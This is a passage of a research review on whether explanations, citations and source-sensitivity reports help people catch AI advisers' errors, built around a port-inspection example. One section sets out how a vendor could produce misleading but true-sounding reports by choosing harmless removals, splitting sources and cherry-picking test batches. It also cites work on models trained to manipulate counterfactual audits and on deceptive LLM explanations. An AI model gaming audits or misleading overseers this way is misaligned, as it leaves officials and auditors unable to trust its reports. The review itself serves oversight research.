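Links to sources are different, because a person who opens one may find that the advice is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI assistant suggested an answer to each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with a written explanation, three links, both or neither.

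| What came with the answer | Correct adherence | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Links were the only addition that made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Without links, people followed wrong answers 11 points more often than right ones, but with links they followed right answers 5 points more often. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the reduction in how often people followed wrong answers.

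The links worked partly because they led to good information. Kim and colleagues took them from the AI search engine Perplexity and found that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, including those attached to wrong answers. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source. If someone had planted a false document at the port, opening it would confirm the mistake.

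Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened at least one link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open any and 19.5% when there were no links. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more suspicious to begin with. People who saw links were also more confident in their final answers, even when the assistant was wrong. Other experiments have found that random citations can raise trust too.

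Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the assistant claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People followed wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. This comparison is less reliable than the others because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Those contradictions arose by accident, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

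Even so, it helps explain why people used these contradictions but ignored the disagreements between assessments of a car. Anyone can divide 213 by 430, see that Brazil has about half the population, and so tell which answer is right from the contradiction itself. If one assessment calls a car's price reasonable and another calls it too high, a buyer learns that one is wrong, but not which.

### The cost of checking

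People check more when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The fact-checker gave a verdict and a certainty score based on two documents. Participants could open the documents on the same screen, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

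This time, 64% of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The difference from the experiment with links may be due to convenience, or fact-checking may have seemed to call for more care. Warren and colleagues had also adjusted the task after early testers focused on the documents and neglected the AI's output.

Written explanations again reduced checking. Among people who saw only the verdict and the certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw an explanation, depending on its type. Some participants called the explanations useful summaries. But the explanations didn't measurably increase overreliance, perhaps because they quoted the documents, which made mistakes easier to notice. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

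Across all groups, people used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. That gap is much wider than in the experiments on cars and hard questions, but Warren and colleagues had no group without documents, so their results don't show how much of the gap was due to the evidence. Participants could also choose to do more research without having to do any, which made rejecting a verdict easier for them than for an official who has to hold a ship for another test.

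Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names so that people's opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results, and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to judge the sources by format, language and, above all, whether a document contained statistics, which some took as a sign of a respectable source. If an adviser hides a source's name to protect it, officials may rely on similar clues, even though a forger can add statistics to any document.

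Checking is harder when the advice is a long text. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, a tool that splits an AI's answers into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in scientific papers. It marks claims that lack support and lists the papers' relevant claims that the AI left out. They tested it with 26 NASA researchers, who each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on plans for exploring Mars. One compared four papers, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Each researcher used PaperTrail for one text and ordinary links to source passages for the other.

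| | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the original (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The researchers trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't make more changes to its text. Time pressure is one likely reason, since they had about 20 minutes per text and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer each new question. One researcher wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered.

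Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much of the text people changed, not whether they removed its mistakes. Correcting a single false figure would barely change the similarity score, so PaperTrail may have helped in ways that the test missed. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in editing. But the gap between trust and behaviour suggests that a questionnaire may not show whether a source-sensitivity report changes decisions, because officials may say that the report has made them more cautious and still approve the same advice.

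A similar tool did better when the task was smaller and the evidence was ready in advance. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) let readers click on a sentence in an AI's answer and see how many source passages supported or contradicted each claim. They could then open a passage in the original paper, or follow its citations to earlier papers, without leaving the screen.

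Fifteen graduate and medical students spent ten minutes examining one claim with this tool and ten minutes examining another with a chatbot that had access to the same papers. After each session, they rewrote the claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool the students had used for each claim rated the rewritten claims higher with this tool than with the chatbot, with averages of 4.00 and 2.87 for overall quality and 4.13 and 3.07 for factual correctness. One student said that with the chatbot "the onus was on me to generate questions from the contradictory perspective."

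The students also remembered more of the evidence with the new tool, but Kambhamettu and colleagues had picked the test items from what it displayed, which gave it an advantage. They tested the tool only as a whole, so the benefit could have come from the sorting of evidence, the direct access to passages or something else. They also prepared the evidence before the sessions, partly by hand, because the software was too slow for live use. The students only had to examine one claim, whereas an official with 40 sources and a queue of ships may not have ten minutes for any of them.

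### Reassurance and warning

Even with easy access to evidence, people need to spend their effort on the right cases. Suppose the port's adviser is wrong about 20 of 100 shipments and the official has time to investigate 20. If the official picks them at random, the adviser will be wrong about roughly four of them. If the official uses some signal to pick 20 shipments, and the adviser is wrong about half of those, the official can find ten errors with the same work.

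A decisive source could be such a signal, but an imperfect one. A weak source can be decisive only when the evidence is finely balanced, and a recommendation to hold at a probability of 52% is wrong 48% of the time even if the adviser makes no arithmetic errors. But a strong source can be decisive even when the probability is well above the threshold, as the laboratory report is if C copies B.

An official who learns that a source is decisive also knows what to check. If the advice depends on the laboratory report, the official can call the laboratory or order a second test without checking the other documents. This would reduce the effort of checking, which seems to have held back the researchers who used PaperTrail. None of these experiments gave participants private information that cast doubt on a particular source, so they leave the main argument for source-sensitivity reports largely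 untested.

They do give a reason to worry about the other kind of report, in which the adviser writes that removing any one source would not change the recommendation. An official may see this as much like two assessments that agree, and the participants who judged cars accepted more of the adviser's mistakes when they saw agreement. The reassurance would be false if the port's adviser had counted B and C as independent.

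## Does being told what would change the answer help people catch errors?

Suppose the laboratory found 40 micrograms of toxin per kilogram. The port's adviser could add "I would release the shipment if the level were below 22" or "I would release the shipment if I had not seen the laboratory report." Researchers have mostly tested statements like the first, which change a fact in the case but not the sources.

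How well their results apply to statements about sources depends on what the reader can check. A doctor who learns that an AI's diagnosis depends on a blood pressure reading can measure the pressure again. An official who learns that the advice depends on a laboratory may not know whether the laboratory is reliable, and rereading its report won't help. But an official who has heard that the laboratory failed an inspection can use the statement about the source immediately. A threshold of 22 is little use to someone who suspects that the laboratory never ran the test. Experiments that change facts may therefore overstate how much statements about sources help readers who know nothing about the sources, and understate how much they help readers who do.

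Such a statement can help people predict what the adviser will do, and it can raise or lower their trust in it. Neither change helps the port unless officials also reject more of the adviser's wrong recommendations without rejecting too many right ones.

### Stroke therapists

The largest reduction in overreliance comes from a very small experiment. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) had seven stroke therapists and ten laypeople watch videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink. The participants scored each movement, saw an AI's score, and then gave a final score.

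In one condition, the AI showed the three measurements that mattered most to its score. In the other, it also showed how those measurements would have to differ to change the score. For example, it gave one patient the top score for range of motion and listed the smaller shoulder and elbow movements that would have led it to give the lowest score. Each participant made eight decisions in each condition, and the AI was wrong in five of the eight.

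With the counterfactual explanations, participants accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong scores, a drop of 46 percentage points. They also rejected 10 more of the 51 right scores, a rise of 20 points. Lee and Chew call this a 21% reduction in overreliance, but 21% is the net gain in right decisions, 29 out of 136.

The net gain depends on how often the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right more than 70% of the time, the explanations would cause more wrong decisions than they prevented.

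The counterfactuals may also not have caused the whole 46-point drop in the acceptance of wrong scores. Without them, therapists did 8.6 points worse on a 100-point scale after seeing wrong scores than they had on their own, compared with 2.8 points worse with them. The other participants did 18.0 points worse without the counterfactuals and 14.0 points worse with them. These differences between conditions are small beside the drop in acceptance. One possible reason is that people's unaided scores already matched the AI's mistakes less often in the counterfactual condition.

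Participants rated their trust in the AI at 74 out of 100 without the counterfactuals and 45 with them. The lower figure was closer to the AI's accuracy of 37.5%. But they found the system with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and took 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. Lee and Chew didn't test whether participants got better at predicting the AI.

### Predicting what the AI will do

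An older experiment did test prediction, and it was closer to leave-one-out because it removed part of the AI's input. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021), an AI answered questions about photographs, such as which sport someone was playing. An image generator then painted over part of the photograph, such as a tennis racket, and the AI answered again. Participants saw the effect of two such removals and predicted whether a third would change the answer. They scored 67.0%, compared with 61.3% for people who had seen no removals and 50% expected from guessing.

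So seeing what happens without one part of the input helps people predict what will happen without another part. It helped them less in predicting errors. In a second test, participants saw examples and then predicted whether the AI would answer the same question correctly about a new photograph.

| Examples participants saw | Correct predictions when the AI was right | Correct predictions when the AI was wrong |
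|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% |
| Random photographs and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% |
| Removals guided by where people look | 73.1% | 54.5% |
| Removals guided by the AI's attention weights | 77.2% | 42.8% |
| Other real photographs with a different answer | 85.9% | 43.8% |

Only the removals guided by where people look made participants clearly better at predicting errors. The real photographs led to the best average score, 64.9%, but only because participants became better at recognising when the AI would be right. The removals guided by the AI's own attention, which software could produce automatically, didn't help participants predict errors. Participants in this experiment didn't have to accept or reject advice.

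A newer experiment measured both prediction and reliance. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate the prices of Dutch houses with an AI's help. Some participants saw changes to the house that would have lowered the AI's valuation by €50,000, given either as exact values, such as a particular floor area and garden size (a point counterfactual), or as a range for each feature (an interval counterfactual). Others saw how much each fact about the house had mattered to the valuation, and others saw no explanation.

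People who saw intervals estimated prices more accurately than people who saw no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation had no clear effect, though the differences among the three kinds could be due to chance. Röber and colleagues interpret the better estimates as a sign of better understanding, but participants could see the AI's valuation, so they could have improved just by staying closer to it. When they later had to predict the AI's valuation without seeing it, no group did better than the others.

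In the last part, participants chose between letting the AI set the price and setting it themselves. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanation. This difference disappeared when the screen hid three of the ten facts about the house. Choosing the AI more often may have been sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so they can't tell whether people who saw intervals would have rejected a bad valuation.

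Other studies also find that people's opinions of counterfactual explanations are a poor guide to the explanations' effects. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people trusted counterfactual explanations more than causal ones and found them more satisfying, but the paper also cites several studies in which counterfactual explanations didn't improve performance. People don't always trust counterfactuals more, either. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians rated how much each kind of explanation had raised their trust, with zero as neutral. Explanations that showed how much each fact had mattered averaged 0.54, and counterfactuals averaged 0.37.

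### Arguing for the advice or against it

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one answer over another, without describing a change in the case. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates for her, noted that many people would choose resistance training, and explained that pilates was better for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would have listed only the merits of pilates.

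Everyone then chose exercises without help. People who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, those who had seen ordinary explanations got 39%, and those who had never had the AI's help got 32%. So the people who had seen contrastive explanations had learned more about exercise. But while they had the AI's help, they had followed 58% of its wrong suggestions, the same share as people with ordinary explanations.

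The design of the experiment may explain this. Whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative it mentioned was also wrong, and usually worse. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people compared two bad options and picked the better one. An adviser that chooses between holding and releasing a shipment doesn't have this problem, because the alternative is right whenever the advice is wrong.

But people often followed wrong suggestions even when they had an alternative in mind. In another version, people chose an exercise first, and the AI then explained why its suggestion was better than theirs. They still followed 59% of its wrong suggestions. In earlier research, people who gave their own answer first were less likely to accept bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues think the explanations cancelled this benefit by arguing against what people had chosen.

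An AI can also argue against its own advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with doctors diagnosing patients and other people answering science questions. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. Afterward, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and 8% when it was lower.

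For some participants, a trust rating above 8 triggered a counter-explanation with the next answer. For example, the AI might diagnose a patient with bronchitis but give one or two reasons why this could be wrong. When trust was this high, overreliance fell by 10–23%, depending on the task and on how well the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. The sum of overreliance and under-reliance fell by 19–36%, so people weren't simply rejecting all of the AI's answers.

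Counter-explanations helped less when everyone saw them with every answer. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust in it did worse if they always saw counter-explanations than if they never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

The wording may not have been the only thing that helped. In a separate test on science questions, making people wait ten seconds before giving a final answer also reduced errors when their trust was high. The method would be hard to use at a port because the AI needs to know how much the official trusts it, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't infer this accurately from people's behaviour. Their participants were told the right answer every time, whereas an official who releases a shipment may never find out whether that was the right decision.

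A statement about a source can work like a counter-explanation. An official who reads "Hold the shipment, but I would release it without the laboratory report" learns how the advice could be wrong. But the official needs information about the laboratory to check it, whereas a doctor given a reason to doubt bronchitis can compare it with the patient's symptoms.

### When checking is worth the effort

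In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. They think this is why explanations didn't reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments. For example, when an AI answers a question about a passage, reading its explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage.

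Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes, but reduced it as the mazes became harder. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow, and people also overrelied less when a right answer paid more. The researchers conclude that overreliance is a choice that depends on effort and reward, not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking.

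*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the format of an explanation can make checking easier or harder. The tool it describes turns an AI's reasoning into a diagram that links premises to conclusions, so a reader who finds a false premise can see which conclusions depend on it. The researchers gave 204 people either the diagram or the same reasoning as text, and deliberately included wrong reasoning in five of the 15 questions. Some participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out when someone could have visited a park, while others chose the picture that completed a pattern.

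| Effect of the diagram, compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 14 points less often | No clear change |
| Replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | No clear change | 19 points more often |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |

On verbal puzzles, the diagram reduced overreliance by 20 points when the puzzles were hard and made no clear difference when they were easy. This fits the argument about effort, because tracing a diagram saves a lot of work on a hard puzzle and little on an easy one. For the visual puzzles, the diagram described shapes abstractly, so people had to keep translating between it and the picture.

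Both groups preferred the format that worked worse for them, so a port that chose its screens by asking officials which they liked could easily pick the wrong one. Wang and colleagues also found that, on verbal puzzles, overreliance fell mainly among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking.

The official can check some sources more easily than others. If the laboratory report is decisive, a phone call may be enough. If the decisive source is an informant whom nobody at the port can reach, the official learns where the advice is weak but can do little about it.

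### What the combined results show

Haag (2026) pooled the results of many experiments in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI). People did better with an AI and its explanations than with no help, but adding explanations to the AI's advice gave only a small further gain. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small gain may be an overestimate.

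The pooled result measures overall performance, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors people caught. A small average effect could also hide effects in opposite directions, as averaging the results from *Graphionale*'s two kinds of puzzle would.

The evidence on trust is also mixed. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found that people tend to trust explainable systems more, but the strength of the relationship varied widely between studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments, and that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses. These counts may overstate the effect of explanations. Some of the studies seem to compare doctors working alone with doctors who had both an AI's advice and its explanation, so the advice could account for much of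 the improvement.

### When overreliance has fallen

Overreliance fell among the stroke therapists and the untrained participants, among people who saw counter-explanations when their trust was high, in the harder mazes, and among people who saw diagrams of verbal reasoning. In all of these cases except possibly the mazes, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Answering first can't be enough on its own, because the people who chose an exercise first still followed most of the AI's wrong suggestions.

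Those people lacked a reason to doubt the AI. Its explanation supported only its own choice. The counterfactuals in the stroke study described what would have justified a different score, and the counter-explanations gave reasons why the AI might be wrong. The diagrams also supported the AI's answer, but they made a faulty step easier to find. People also needed to be able to judge what they were reading without redoing the whole task. The evidence that warnings work better when they are rare comes from a single set of experiments, and the stroke study may show only that people benefit from doubting an AI that is usually wrong.

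The statement "I would release the shipment without the laboratory report" could meet these conditions if the official reading it has already formed a view of the shipment and can call the laboratory. It gives an official with no view and no way to check no more reason to reject the advice than the used-car buyers had when the AI's two assessments disagreed.

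## How can a disclosure look rigorous without informing anyone?

An official who can't check a source-sensitivity report may still be impressed by it. If the adviser lists 40 sources, mentions 820 test runs and concludes that no single source is decisive, the official may approve the advice more confidently without understanding it any better. This can happen even when nobody intends to mislead.

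### Trusting the form

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people each asked ten questions of their own on a website and got short answers from ChatGPT. Each answer came with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

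People trusted answers with citations more, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted random citations less than relevant ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but the one direct comparison they describe between random citations and none covers only answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, and answers without citations averaged 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance. So random citations seem to stop raising trust once people check them.

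Participants hovered over a citation to see its address in only 193 of 1,976 answers, and more than half of the participants never did. They gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, though people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

Even the relevant citations weren't faithful, because the website searched for them after ChatGPT had written the answer.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated answers from Google's AI search on topics such as vaccines and inflation. Adding links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and trust hardly changed. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but there was no sign that they noticed the bad ones. Li and Aral call this a "veneer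 of rigor". The experiment doesn't show that people would accept a list of references that were all false, because the researchers replaced only one link per answer.

People also seem to prefer irrelevant citations to none when they use AI search for their own purposes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI answers to their own questions. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to judge whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) were both associated with winning votes. These are correlations, so answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. But a developer who trained a model on such votes could end up teaching it to add citations whether or not they supported the claims.

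Explanations can be empty too. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages, 60% of people agreed to a request without a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

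Eiband and colleagues tested an empty explanation in a diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for their mother, who, according to the instructions, disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it. Four of the ten who saw a real explanation did, and so did four of the ten who were told only that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". These groups are too small to prove much.

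In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave chess players advice with a useful explanation ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"), an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous") or none. The three groups were about equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in how they later played without help. Players who had seen useful explanations scored 0.129 on a measure of speed and accuracy, compared with 0.102 for those who had seen empty ones.

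In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people who saw less meaningful explanations of how a system classified images underestimated its accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations didn't make people trust a bad classifier.

These results may differ because some defects are easier to see than others. Anyone can tell when an explanation of a picture makes no sense, but an irrelevant citation looks like a good one until someone opens the source. A source-sensitivity report is more like the citation, because an official can't tell from reading it whether anyone ran the tests.

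One remedy is to include reasons to doubt the advice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that most participants could not solve. Half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
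| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Arguments on both sides were the only addition whose results were clearly in the right direction for both kinds of answer. But each group had only 25 people, each judging four wrong answers, so the difference between 53% and 47% could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can also check whether a disclosure's content matters by comparing it with an empty disclosure, as Eiband and colleagues recommend. A port could give some officials accurate reports on past shipments and give others the same reports with the sources' names shuffled. If the second group decided just as well as the first, the accurate reports weren't informing anyone.

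### Testing only what is easy

An honest tester can produce an impressive report by running many tests of the same simple kind. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) criticises this habit among mathematical modellers, who often test which inputs matter by changing one at a time and keeping the others fixed.

Saltelli and Annoni use geometry to show how little a modeller explores by changing one input at a time. Suppose a model has two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, so that the possible combinations fill a square. A modeller who starts in the middle moves only along a horizontal or vertical line. All the tested points therefore lie inside the circle that just touches the square's four sides. This circle covers 79% of the square and misses the corners, where both inputs are extreme.

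With three inputs, the square becomes a cube and the circle becomes a sphere, which fills 52% of it. For k inputs, the share is

π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share shrinks quickly because a cube with more dimensions has more corners, and most of its volume is near them. Even this share is generous, because the modeller tests a few points on lines through the sphere, not the whole sphere.

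Each source is usually either present or absent, so an adviser with n sources has 2ⁿ possible combinations. Leave-one-out covers n + 1 of them, including the full set.

| Inputs or sources | Share of the cube inside the sphere | Share of source combinations that leave-one-out covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 75% |
| 3 | 52% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 0.002% |

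This argument doesn't show how many of the untested combinations matter. If the effects of the sources add up, a tester can calculate the effect of any combination from the effects of removing each source alone. Most combinations also have no practical importance, since nobody expects a random half of the port's sources to fail together. The dangerous cases are those where several sources fail for the same reason, as when two news reports rely on one informant, and leave-one-out never tests them.

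Saltelli and Annoni recommend changing several inputs at once. A tester at the port could remove groups of sources that might fail together, then some random pairs in case the groups missed an important combination. If 5% of all pairs would reverse the recommendation, 60 random pairs would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. At 20 runs per pair, that takes 1,200 runs, compared with 15,600 to test every pair among 40 sources. If nobody has tested any combinations, the adviser should say so when stating that no single source is decisive.

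### Choosing what to report

The company that sells an AI adviser usually wants people to trust the adviser, and may also decide which tests to run. It can then produce a reassuring report without writing anything false.

- **Harmless removals.** The company could remove the crew list, the ship's timetable and the weather forecast, and report that the recommendation survived every test.
- **Convenient definitions.** Suppose C copies B, so that the laboratory report is decisive. If the laboratory sends a cover letter, a table and a certificate that all state the result, the company could count them as three sources. Removing any one would change nothing, and the adviser could truthfully write that no single source is decisive.
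- **Repeated tests.** Suppose the adviser recommends holding the shipment in only 40% of runs without the laboratory report. In a batch of five runs, it will still recommend holding in most of them 32% of the time. A company that tries up to five batches has an 85% chance of getting at least one such batch, and could report only that one.

*How do I fool you?* (2019) provides the best evidence that selective reporting can mislead people. In an experiment with 41 experts, some saw explanations of a model that they would have distrusted if they had known how it worked. Their trust depended mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender, and misleading explanations led people to trust the model even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

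An adviser could also learn to write misleading explanations if its developer rewarded it for persuading people. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones.

Counterfactual explanations can also be manipulated in a more technical way. Software often finds them by starting from a person's data and changing it step by step until the model's answer changes. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer can train a model to mislead this search. An auditor who used the ordinary search would find that two groups of applicants needed similar changes to get a loan. But if someone made a small, secret alteration to one group's data before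 the search began, it would find much smaller changes for that group, up to 20 times smaller in some tests. One defence the paper examined was to start the search from randomly altered data, which makes its path harder for the developer to predict.

Leave-one-out is less exposed to this trick because it doesn't have to search for a change. But a developer who knew which removals an auditor would try could still train the adviser to give reassuring answers in those cases. So the port, not the company, should decide what counts as a source and which ones to remove. It should make those choices before seeing any results, keep them from the company until the tests begin, and record every run.

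Companies would still have an incentive to leave out bad news. When Li and Aral highlighted uncertain statements in AI answers, trust fell by 0.16 points, more than links had raised it. Some of the lost trust may have been undeserved, but a company competing for users has a reason to add links and omit the warnings.

### Judging the process by its appearance

Even professionals find it hard to tell from a finished report how carefully someone produced it. *Measuring Attributes of Rigor in Information Analysis* (Zelik, Patterson and Woods, 2010) describes eight attributes of rigorous intelligence analysis, including how widely analysts search for information, whether they check it and whether they consider other hypotheses. Another is sensitivity analysis, which at its most rigorous means working out how strong a conclusion would be if individual pieces of support proved unreliable. This is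 close to what a source-sensitivity report does.

In related studies, Zelik and colleagues asked professional intelligence analysts to judge the rigour of finished analyses, then showed them how each one had been produced. The analysts changed their judgments after seeing the process. The writing and structure, which they could judge from the start, hadn't shown how much work lay behind the conclusions. A section headed "sensitivity analysis" could mislead an official in the same way, because it suggests a careful process without showing one. Scoring rules can have this weakness too, and graders in Marcoci and colleagues' study complained of "box-ticking".

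Using AI to judge the reports may not help. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had language models assess forecasts of a household's electricity use, sometimes with a written explanation of the forecast. Such explanations had scored at least 4 out of 5 for text quality in earlier work. Yet they didn't make the models' assessments more accurate in any of five tasks, and they seemed to make the models worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data. A control with empty text suggested that the presence of an explanation, rather than its content, made the models more confident. The experiment doesn't show how people would react, but a port that asks one model to audit another should be wary of having the auditing model grade the quality of the writing.

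The remedy is to let an auditor inspect the process. The auditor needs the list of sources, the exact documents, the removals and the result of every run, including runs the adviser didn't mention. The official who must decide about a ship this afternoon can't read all that, so this log helps only if someone else reads it.

### Does an unread report still do some good?

Someone who favours disclosure might reply that disclosures can be useful even if officials don't read them. To write that the advice doesn't depend on the laboratory, someone has to rerun the adviser without the laboratory's report. That person may find a problem and fix it before the advice reaches the official. The disclosure also gives auditors a record to check later.

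In the Curveball case, the CIA executive assistant who knew how little evidence would be left without Curveball called his meeting two months after the National Intelligence Estimate came out. If the agencies had been required to write down what would remain without each important source, someone might have noticed the problem before publication, though nobody can know whether the agencies would have changed the estimate.

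In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on whether people think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves, and found that accountability helps only under certain conditions. It works best when people know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how they reached their conclusion. People who have to justify a decision they have already made often just defend it. So the prospect of a competent auditor might improve the work of the people who build and test an adviser, even if officials never read the reports. If they expect nobody to examine the reports, there would be little such effect. The research studied people, so it doesn't show that an AI adviser will reason better because it has to produce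 a report.

There is stronger evidence that a record helps auditors. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) audited three AI search products with 303 questions and found that the products frequently cited sources inaccurately. The researchers could check this because the products displayed their citations. Xu and colleagues could recalculate thousands of meta-analyses because the original reviewers had recorded which trials they used.

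But finding errors doesn't ensure that anyone corrects them. *DeepTRACE*, a 2025 follow-up audit by some of the same researchers, found that some AI search and research products still left most of their relevant statements unsupported. The products and measures had changed, so the two audits don't show a trend. In medicine, too, few systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Ordinary readers won't reliably apply this pressure either. They rarely check citations, and when they vote, they favour irrelevant ones almost as much as useful ones. The pressure has to come from an auditor who can repeat the tests and a port that can penalise the company for false reports.

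Such an auditor could check a random sample of reports. If 10% of reports contained a false claim about a source, repeating the tests for 30 randomly chosen reports would expose at least one false report about 96% of the time. If each report had 40 sources, this would take 24,600 runs, regardless of how many shipments the port handled. Repeating the company's own tests would catch invented results, but it wouldn't reveal whether the company had chosen harmless removals or convenient definitions, so the auditor would also have to choose some removals independently.

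A report can make the company more careful even if it goes unread, but officials may also accept bad advice because the report looks rigorous. The port can avoid this by keeping the full record for the auditor and off the official's screen.

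## How should a source report be written and tested?

Even if an auditor gets the full record, the official needs a version short enough to read before deciding about a ship. This short version should include what would change the advice and how that was determined.

### What the report should contain

Suppose again that news report C copies B and the port holds shipments above 50%, so the laboratory report is decisive. A tester has run the adviser 20 times with all the sources, 20 times without each one, and 20 times without both news reports. The adviser could then write:

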